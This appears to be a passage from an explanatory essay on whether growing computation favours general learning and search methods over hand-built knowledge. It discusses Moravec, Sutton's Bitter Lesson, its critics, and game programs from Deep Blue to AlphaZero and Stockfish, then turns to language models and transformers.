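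His clearest case is character recognition. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. They relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and did very little learning. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned all their letter shapes that way. Programs for reading handwriting, which the US Post Office used to sort mail, developed similarly.

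Speech recognition needed more computing power. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry for processing sound. A learning program had set the tables of probabilities that served as its word detectors, using hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers.

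Search benefited too. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A 1-MIPS machine with enough memory would have taken nearly five years.

These cases fit the crossover account, but they don't isolate computing power as the cause. Moravec had no results comparing old and new programs given equal computation, and memory and collections of examples were also growing. Faster machines also let robot vision do more, whatever type of program it used. By his account, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line and 10 MIPS to follow a complex patch of gray, while following a road took 100 MIPS.

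Another reason Moravec expected learning to take over was that people can write only so much by hand. Robot programs were entirely hand-coded when they filled a few hundred thousand bytes. By 1998 they filled tens of millions, and most of the content came from examples. He saw a parallel in biology, where an insect's genes hold enough information to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but human genes hold only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so experience has to supply much of the rest.

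### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that take advantage of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

His argument begins with the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton then makes four historical observations:

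1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search and learning.

The third observation goes further than the invented example, in which built-in knowledge does no harm and the other program improves faster. Sutton gives several reasons why such knowledge might do harm. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other, they become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-written knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to combine with general methods. The first two reasons concern researchers' behaviour, so they could slow a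 whole field without making any particular program worse.

He also argues that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and leave out the ideas themselves, because the world they describe is endlessly complicated. Critics have concentrated on this argument, which is more radical than the claim that computation matters.

Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech and vision. In speech, he describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of unseen states and use recordings to estimate how likely each state is to produce a given sound or lead to another state. These statistical methods took much more computation, and Sutton reports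 that they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate language processing as well, and deep learning later improved speech recognition further with even less human knowledge.

AI laboratories typically had just under 1 MIPS when the competition took place, so Moravec's figure of 100 MIPS can't be a general threshold. The amount of computation at which search and learning overtake hand-written knowledge depends on the task and on how good the available knowledge is.

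### AlexNet

Computer vision programs had long started from features that people designed. SIFT, a widely used kind, describes small patches of an image with numbers that change little when an object turns or appears at a different size. AlexNet instead learned its features from labeled photographs.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, describes a network with 60 million parameters that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It trained on about 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a collection that people had labeled by hand. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, a graphics chip sold for video games, so it was split across two.

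| Test | AlexNet | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 images, first guess wrong | 37.5% | 45.7% |
| 2010 images, correct label not among five guesses | 17.0% | 25.7% |
| 2012 competition, correct label not among five guesses | 15.3% | 26.2% |

(The conference's summary page gives AlexNet's 2010 error rates as 39.7 and 18.9 percent, slightly worse than in the full paper. A variant of the network produced the 2012 result.)

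The competing method in the first two rows used SIFT features. AlexNet's developers expected it to improve simply with faster chips and larger datasets, as a general method should.

Earlier researchers could not have trained AlexNet. At one operation per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would have taken about 16,000 years to perform the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP required, and a 500-MIPS machine of 1998 would have taken more than 30. Those researchers also lacked the labeled photographs used to train it, so AlexNet is evidence that computation was necessary, but not that it was sufficient.

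What counts as hand-built also changes over time. Albanie spent months at Oxford designing specialized neural networks for vision. In early 2021 a simpler system beat his approach because its makers had used far more computation to train it. His networks were more general than SIFT but contained much more human design than the system that beat them.

### Was knowledge the real limit?

Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's examples came from a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computers were too slow for them. They had chosen problems where they believed progress depended on how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge people would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers would do little for the problems they had chosen.

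Moravec replied that pioneers such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge, and Moravec did not answer directly.

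The success of language models suggests that more computation can help machines acquire knowledge. Reflection AI's Beam learned from 23.8 trillion tokens of text, which contain much of the knowledge that earlier researchers had tried to write down as rules. Learning from one token took about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer 39 hours. So computation also limited the acquisition of knowledge, at least with this method. Hanson was still right that computing power alone is not enough, because people first had to write the text and digitize it.

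Włodzisław Duch, another commentator on Moravec's paper, doubted that speed would solve AI's classic problems, such as how to represent complex knowledge. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and achieved little. This is a fair objection to the idea that any program will work if the machine is fast enough, but it supports the crossover account, in which speed does little for a program that depends on hand-written knowledge.

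### The human design inside the winners

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems were full of human ingenuity. His first example was convolutional networks, such as AlexNet. The designers of these networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

Suppose a picture has 40,000 points and a detector looks at patches of 10 × 10. A convolutional network learns 100 parameters for the detector and applies them everywhere. A network that learned a separate detector for each point would need 4 million parameters, as well as training examples of the same shape all over the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn to recognise a shape wherever it appears would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

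Brooks also argued that learning shifts human work to labeling the training images, choosing the network's structure and designing the training procedure. People may also leave out something important. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network could not reliably work out an object's true color from the color in the camera image. Brooks saw no real difference between building in that ability and labeling enough examples to teach it.

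The convolutional design uses one fact about pictures and works for stop signs, cats and tumors alike. A rule that stop signs are red helps only with stop signs, so people have to supply another rule for the next task. A reader who commented on Brooks's post suggested a useful test: built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Sutton also accepts convolution as part of modern vision systems in his essay. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation, and that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. Brooks's objection therefore refutes the extreme claim that human design no longer matters, but not the claim that the most useful designs are those that gain most from computation.

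Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including data, electricity and human effort. He feared that individuals and university departments could no longer afford the research, which has largely happened at the frontier. He also cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, the hundred-thousandfold increase in the invented example would take more than 330 years. But performance per dollar has kept improving much faster than that.

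The physicist Michael Nielsen raised a different problem, which is that "ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred. Until then, a program that combines human knowledge with heavy computation may be the best choice. In the invented example, if each tenfold increase in computation added 6 points to the general method's score instead of 8, the crossover would move from 10⁵ to about 3 × 10⁷, and the wait at 49 percent a year would grow from 29 years to 43. Researchers rarely know these slopes in advance, so the lesson is little help in deciding when to switch.

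Nielsen also collected cases in which built-in knowledge remained valuable. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some calculations in particle physics are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that Sutton's lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why the lesson fits speech and vision so well, since people can't write down how they recognize a face, and why it fits less well in physics, where researchers can state symmetries exactly.

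### The hardware lottery

In the essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) questioned whether the winning methods were better. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks, a good idea that looked like a bad one for decades because of the hardware available. Researchers had the essential ideas by the end of the 1980s but had to run them on ordinary processors, which suit these networks far less well than graphics chips do. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores in an experiment where a network learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hooker suspects that other good ideas look bad now for the same reason, and she mentions capsule networks, a type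 of vision network whose operations run poorly on current chips.

Her argument shows that computation doesn't have a single price. Suppose two general methods each need a hundred-thousandfold increase in performance per dollar to overtake a hand-built rival. The first is limited by arithmetic and the second by memory speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and about 8 percent a year for memory speed. At those rates, the first method would need about 34 years and the second about 150. Researchers would have good reason to give up on the second even if it were better in every other respect.

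When a method succeeds, chipmakers can reinforce its lead by designing hardware for it, as Nvidia did when it began designing circuits for neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several rounds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) offers a more hopeful view. It argues that researchers can influence hardware too, because developing methods for chips that are not yet widely available helps create a market for those chips.

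Beren (2023) argues in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* that deep learning's success is not arbitrary, because brains use the same basic strategy of training a large, fairly unstructured network to make predictions. Brains have little energy, so their neurons are sparsely connected and fire slowly. Graphics chips have plenty of power but work best on large, dense grids of numbers, so the networks they run compute many unnecessary connections. If such different hardware favors the same strategy, the strategy's success is unlikely to be an accident of chip design.

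Beren admits that he overstates his case for effect, and it is still unclear how closely the brain's learning resembles a network's. His argument is also compatible with Hooker's. Learning in large networks could be a good strategy on almost any hardware, while the choice of design, such as transformers over a rival, could still depend on the chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to find out how the losing ideas would have done on hardware that suited them.

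### What would count against the thesis

If people decide which methods were "general" only after seeing which ones won, the lesson can't be proved wrong. Nielsen noticed a related problem with the choice of tasks. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and algorithms based on human understanding had brought more progress in factoring whole numbers than Moore's law had. Supporters of the lesson can reply that these are not AI problems, but then they risk defining AI as whatever conventional programming does badly. The economist DeLong, in *Richard S. Sutton*, accepts the lesson for problems that resemble search or learning and asks where that set ends.

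A fair test must define which methods count as general before comparing results. Researchers could call a method general if it works on several tasks with little change and improves steadily over a wide range of compute budgets, then see whether it overtakes specialized ones on a new task. The thesis would be wrong about that task if a specialized method stayed ahead at every feasible budget, or if its score rose just as fast with more computation. By this standard, the symmetry-based programs in physics count against any claim that the thesis holds for all tasks.

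Moravec's predictions show how hard it is to tell in advance which algorithm will make the best use of growing computing power. In the 1998 exchange, he wrote that methods of control and learning more specialized for particular situations seemed much better for robots than neural networks. He reasoned that the brain has to make do with shallow masses of very slow components, while robots have fast processors that can carry out long sequences of steps. He was right that computing power would matter and that learning would spread, but neural networks gained the most.

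Language models are the hardest to classify. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, writes that researchers at leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from more computation without further work. They assume that language models qualify, since the models improve predictably with more training compute.

In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Patel told Sutton that people used his essay "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models exploit massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of researchers relying too heavily on what people know. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson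 compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy sees merit in this criticism because people shape the models at every stage, from the training text to the rewards. But he doubts that the usual examples of learning from nothing, such as Go, apply more widely, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They succeeded by using enormous amounts of computation to learn from the internet, but the internet is finite. He also rejected synthetic data, which programs generate for training, as a way around that limit. His former student Khurram Javed explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

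Either outcome could then be taken as support for general methods, by supporters of language models if those models stay ahead, or by Sutton if systems that learn from experience replace them. The two sides actually disagree about whether human text is a useful starting point or a trap. Patel suggested that a model could learn from text first and from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice.

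Developers are already combining learning from text with practice on tasks. Beam learned from text first, then practised tasks for about twice as many chip-days, although people still chose the tasks and decided what counted as success.

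## Game-playing programs

Games provide the longest and cleanest record for testing this account. The rules of chess and Go have not changed since computers began playing them, and every game produces a result. The Elo system turns those results into ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75 percent chance of winning.

### Why chess escaped the shortage

The best chess programs avoided the stagnation in computing power available to AI research because they ran on supercomputers or special machines of similar power. Moravec attributes their access to this hardware to publicity. A winning chess computer brought its sponsor free advertising worth millions of dollars, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel each backed computer chess at some point after 1960.

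Two game-playing programs from 1958 ran on an IBM 704. Alex Bernstein's chess program played very badly, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how to weigh the features of a position, beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey. So learning could already work on a very slow computer if the game was simple enough.

The best chess programs rose from an Elo rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). That is roughly 270 points for each tenfold increase, although some of the gains came from better ideas rather than more computation.

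### How Deep Blue searched

Early chess programmers tried to imitate how people think about the game. According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), Chess 4.5, in the late 1970s, was the first program whose play suggested that raw speed might work better. Hsu designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws.

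Deep Blue used minimax search, a method that Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each final position, mostly by how much more material it has than its opponent. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a program has to examine. Suppose the program knows that move A keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer move B by winning its queen. It can drop B without examining any other reply, because B is already worse than A. If the program examines good moves first, it can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu calculates that pruning made its search up to 40 billion times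 faster.

That factor is larger than the ten-million-fold growth in search over forty years, but it depended on hardware as well as the algorithm, because the saving grows with the size of the search. A program that can examine only a thousand positions gains a factor of about a thousand at best, so faster computers made the same algorithm more valuable.

Deep Blue also searched beyond its normal depth when pieces could still capture each other, since stopping halfway through an exchange gives a misleading score. In an early measurement, this was as useful as searching four half-moves deeper, but required examining only two to four times as many positions. Four more half-moves of ordinary search could require examining a thousand times as many.

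For a search 12 half-moves deep, one processor handled the first four, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions four half-moves further, and 480 chess chips completed the last four. Along forcing lines, where one side has few sensible replies, the search reached about 40 half-moves. The chips could have examined about a billion positions a second at full speed but averaged 200 million, or 20 percent of peak, close to Beam's utilization three decades later. (Moravec gives 256 chips and 32 processors.)

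Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for massive search, but Hsu's account also credits chess knowledge. In the first match, in 1996, Kasparov was level with the machine after four games, then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the 1997 rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and treated speed as secondary. More programming could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. The team also adjusted the weights of positional features between games.

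### The comparison with Kasparov's brain

To compare Deep Blue with the brain, Moravec first converted its speed to MIPS. A chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's search was equivalent to

200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of his 100 million MIPS for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case man and machine brought about the same computing power to the board.

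Nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to a billion MIPS, an efficiency of 1/300 would fit, and would sound just as plausible for an organ that evolved to do other things. The comparison could therefore support almost any estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's speed in MIPS is also uncertain. Hsu puts the work per position at up to 40,000 instructions, which would raise Deep Blue to as much as 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

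Kasparov also chose his moves quite differently from Deep Blue. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human at two positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, the same conversion would rate Kasparov's chess at 0.03 MIPS, which is absurd as a measure of his brain. One match is also weak evidence that the two were equally strong. AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that the 1997 result does not imply that Deep Blue was the better player overall.

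### From TD-Gammon to AlphaGo

Backgammon was an early success for machine learning. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. After each move, the program adjusted its previous estimate of who would win towards its new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. Deep search requires a lot of computation in backgammon because two dice can fall in 21 different ways, which multiplies the number of positions to examine at each turn. Evaluating a single position well therefore matters more than in chess. TD-Gammon's evaluation was learned rather than tuned by hand, but its inputs still included some hand-designed features of the position.

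Go was much harder. Programs that learned from self-play reached only a weak amateur level. Others reached a strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search guided by rules from human experts. This search evaluates a position by simulating many lines of play, mostly exploring the moves that look best.

AlphaGo, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, combined this search with two neural networks. The first, which proposed moves, learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. The second estimated who would win. The networks replaced much of the hand-written guidance, though AlphaGo kept some hand-made inputs and quick simulated games.

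In the version that became standard in later programs, each simulation chooses the move with the highest total of two numbers:

average result so far + c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

*P* is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has 80 visits, an average result of 0.55 and *P* = 0.5, so its total is about 0.61. Move B has 4 visits, an average of 0.40 and *P* = 0.2, but its total is 0.80, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.40, five more visits bring its total down to about 0.60 and the search returns to A.

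### Removing human knowledge

DeepMind then removed human knowledge step by step:

| Program | What it no longer used | Training | Chips during play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Much of the hand-written guidance | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | – | Several months | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-made inputs, quick simulated games | 3 days | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against the 2016 version |
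| AlphaGo Zero, larger | The same | 40 days | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | Go's symmetries, tuning for each game | 700,000 steps | 4 TPUs | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish at chess |
| MuZero | The rules, when searching ahead | 1 million steps | – | Matched AlphaZero |

TPUs are Google's own AI chips. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, dates AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, to October 2015 and those against Lee Sedol to March 2016. AlphaGo Master, a later version whose training still started with human games, beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

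AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with little built-in knowledge beyond the rules. A single network proposed moves and estimated who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the program trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Training the network used 64 GPUs, in addition to the hardware that played the games.

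An experiment by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, comes close to testing the crossover directly. They trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and the other on games it played against itself. The network trained on human games was always better at predicting human moves and was stronger at first, but this early advantage disappeared with more computation, and the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. Both programs learned to play, though, so the experiment compares learning from people with learning from experience and doesn't test hand-written rules.

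Methods improved along with computation. Silver and colleagues found that a better network structure, taken from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the program's two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs and beat a program that needed 48, so better methods had reduced the hardware needed for play while making the program stronger.

Search still mattered a great deal. The larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 without looking ahead, slightly below the 2015 program, and 5,185 with search. The program also kept a little built-in knowledge, including how to score the game, the board's grid structure, and the fact that turning or reflecting a position does not change its value.

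Nobody could have trained the larger version of AlphaGo Zero in Deep Blue's day. OpenAI's figures imply that the training took about 1.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations. At one operation per instruction, a machine running at Deep Blue's 8 × 10¹² instructions per second would have needed about 600 years to complete it.

### One method for several games

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then used nearly identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), even though their convolutional networks were better suited to Go than to chess. In chess, a pawn's options depend on where it stands, and a queen can affect the far side of the board.

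AlphaZero surpassed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than 2, and the 2016 version of AlphaGo after 8. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs played the training games. A single TPU would have taken more than two years to play the games AlphaZero needed to surpass Stockfish. In 100-game matches at one minute a move, the fully trained program did not lose a game to Stockfish and beat Elmo 90–8 with two draws.

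AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Running AlphaZero's large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's hand-written scoring, so the lower count doesn't prove that AlphaZero used less computation, though people often read it that way. Critics objected to the match conditions, partly because Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. DeepMind later gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes and a normal tournament clock, and AlphaZero still won, as *Learning to Play* describes.

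*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches without using the game's rules. AlphaZero used the rules to work out what the board would look like after each move. MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns how a move changes that list. From the list it predicts the likely moves, the likely winner and any points scored on the way, which is all the search needs, so it never has to reconstruct the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation for each position.

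The same program played 57 Atari video games. Its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's after 12 hours of training, compared with 1,921 percent after five days for the previous best program. But looking ahead helped much less than in Go, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in these games. If so, the model's accuracy limits how much extra search can help, which is a serious problem outside games, where perfect simulators are rare.

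### How strength grows with computation

The DeepMind programs cost too much for most researchers to study at many scales. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) avoided this expense by using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using about 500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics chips.

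Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, where a player with twice as many draws as the other wins two-thirds of the time. Training may find strategies in a similar way, but Jones notes that the similarity could be a coincidence.

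Larger boards needed more computation by a predictable factor:

| For each step up in board size | Change |
|---|---|
| Compute needed to improve on random play | 4 times as much |
| Compute needed for perfect play | 7 times as much |
| Gap between random and perfect play | 500 Elo points wider |

Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes 7⁶, or nearly 120,000, times as much training as on a 3 × 3 board, because each of the six steps up in size multiplies the training needed by seven. Results from the small boards accurately predicted those from the larger ones, with no sudden jumps in ability. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

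At 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, a project with a fixed budget gains about 87 points a year from hardware that improves 49 percent a year, even if nobody learns anything more about Hex. The crossover account requires this kind of steady improvement from a general method. But Jones did not measure how a hand-built program improves with computation, so the experiments show only one of the two curves.

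Jones also found that training can replace search during play. A program with ten times the training could match a rival while using about a fifteenth of the search. Suppose one program takes 10¹⁶ FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10⁹ to choose a move, while another takes 10¹⁷ and 10⁸. If they play equally well, the second uses less computation overall only after about 64 million moves. Heavy training therefore makes sense for a program that many people will use, but one that will play only a few important games can rely more on search. Jones was surprised that the trade-off was so even, since search seems to take so much less computation. He explained that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

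### New programs on old machines

Modern chess programs can show how much of the progress since Deep Blue came from software. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, the pseudonymous writer hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, could examine. The program fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. On a typical 1997 PC, it would have been rated about 3,000, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

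This is the best evidence against Moravec's comparison. If 68 MIPS is enough to match Kasparov, champion-level chess takes less than a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain, rather than a thirtieth. The experiment assumed a modern amount of memory, and hippke puts the error in the speed estimates at up to 50 percent, but neither is nearly enough to explain the difference.

It also complicates the thesis, because a better hand-built program would have beaten the world champion on a cheap computer three years before a supercomputer did. Developers might not have been able to write such a program in 1994, though. Stockfish's developers find improvements by having versions of the program play each other tens of thousands of times, which would have taken years on the computers of the time. Some improvements in software therefore depended on cheap computation.

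The same experiments offer some support for a crossover. Leela Chess Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaZero, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a slow 1990s processor. The hand-built Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half as much computation, so it was ahead when computation was limited, as the thesis predicts. The gap is modest, and the hardware lottery may account for part of it, because ordinary processors are poorly suited to neural networks.

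In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed two tests for comparing old and new chess programs. The first measures how little computation a new program needs to beat an old program running on an old machine. The second measures how much computation the old program needs to keep up with the new program running on a new machine. The results can differ widely because programmers design programs for the computers they have.

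hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the second kind of test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors had become about eight times faster in the meantime, and that speedup closed half of the rating gap on an independent list. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, did much worse. On a modern machine it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. By hippke's estimate, about 200 times as much computation had raised its rating by 274 points, only 23 percent of the 1,215-point gap between the two programs on the machines of their own times.

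Hardware explains about half of the progress over roughly a decade and less than a quarter over 25 years. The share falls because each increase in computation adds less to an old program's strength. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, but Rebel's poor result fits the thesis in one respect, because a program written for scarce computation gains surprisingly little when computation becomes plentiful.

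### Stockfish adopts a neural network

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written scoring of positions with a small neural network but kept the fast alpha-beta search. Because a chess move changes only one or two pieces, the program can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 test games. The better scoring more than made up for the slower search, which examined roughly half as many positions each second (Copeland, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*).

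Stockfish's hand-written scoring was still about 250 points weaker than its neural networks when the developers deleted it in August 2023, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to judge positions with neural networks alone. The change removed decades of expert chess knowledge from that part of the program, much as Sutton would expect.

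Stockfish's search, however, still contains many rules that people devised for chess, and programmers keep improving it. Stockfish 17 could analyze games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at about the same quality. Stockfish 18 and 19, both released in 2026, each gained up to about 45 points over the previous version. On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second, more than twice Deep Blue's rate. It continued to dominate computer chess tournaments.

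Developers have put some chess knowledge back into the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. According to the developers, both changes made the program stronger, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress.

Much of Stockfish's ability to evaluate positions now comes from a more general program, Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's developers trained version 18 on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and version 19 on hundreds of billions. Leela's large network is too slow to run at every step of Stockfish's search, so the developers use its evaluations during training to teach a much smaller network to imitate them. In chess, general learning methods have replaced hand-written rules for evaluating positions,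 but a specialized search still makes the best use of the computation available during a game.

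## Generative models of language and images

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token of a text. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 25 percent, the loss on that token is 1.39, and at 100 percent the loss is zero.

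Learning to predict the next token can teach a model a lot because text contains many other tasks. A model can't reliably continue "4,817 + 7,652 =" without learning to add, since there are too many such sums to memorize. A small network makes most of its early gains on spelling and common phrases. Much of the remaining error comes from tokens that depend on facts, arithmetic or something said a page earlier, and a larger network has the capacity to learn to predict those too.

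Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how far this goes with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Without training it further for particular tasks, they gave it an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, and let it continue the text. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several, which beat systems trained specifically for the test. Smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, did worse on most tasks, and examples helped them less. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests.

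### Why the transformer suited parallel chips

Before 2017 the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each step needs the result of the previous one, so training time grows in proportion to the text's length. This left chips that could do thousands of multiplications at once underused. Researchers could use more of a chip's capacity by processing many texts together, but only as many as fit in its memory.

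The transformer removed the waiting. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. In "the nurse lost her keys, so she called home", a large weight on "nurse" lets the network use that word when it processes "she". The training text is already complete, so the chip can process every position at once, and nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) preferred this formula to an alternative of similar theoretical complexity because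 fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. That supports Hooker's argument that the available hardware helps determine which ideas succeed.

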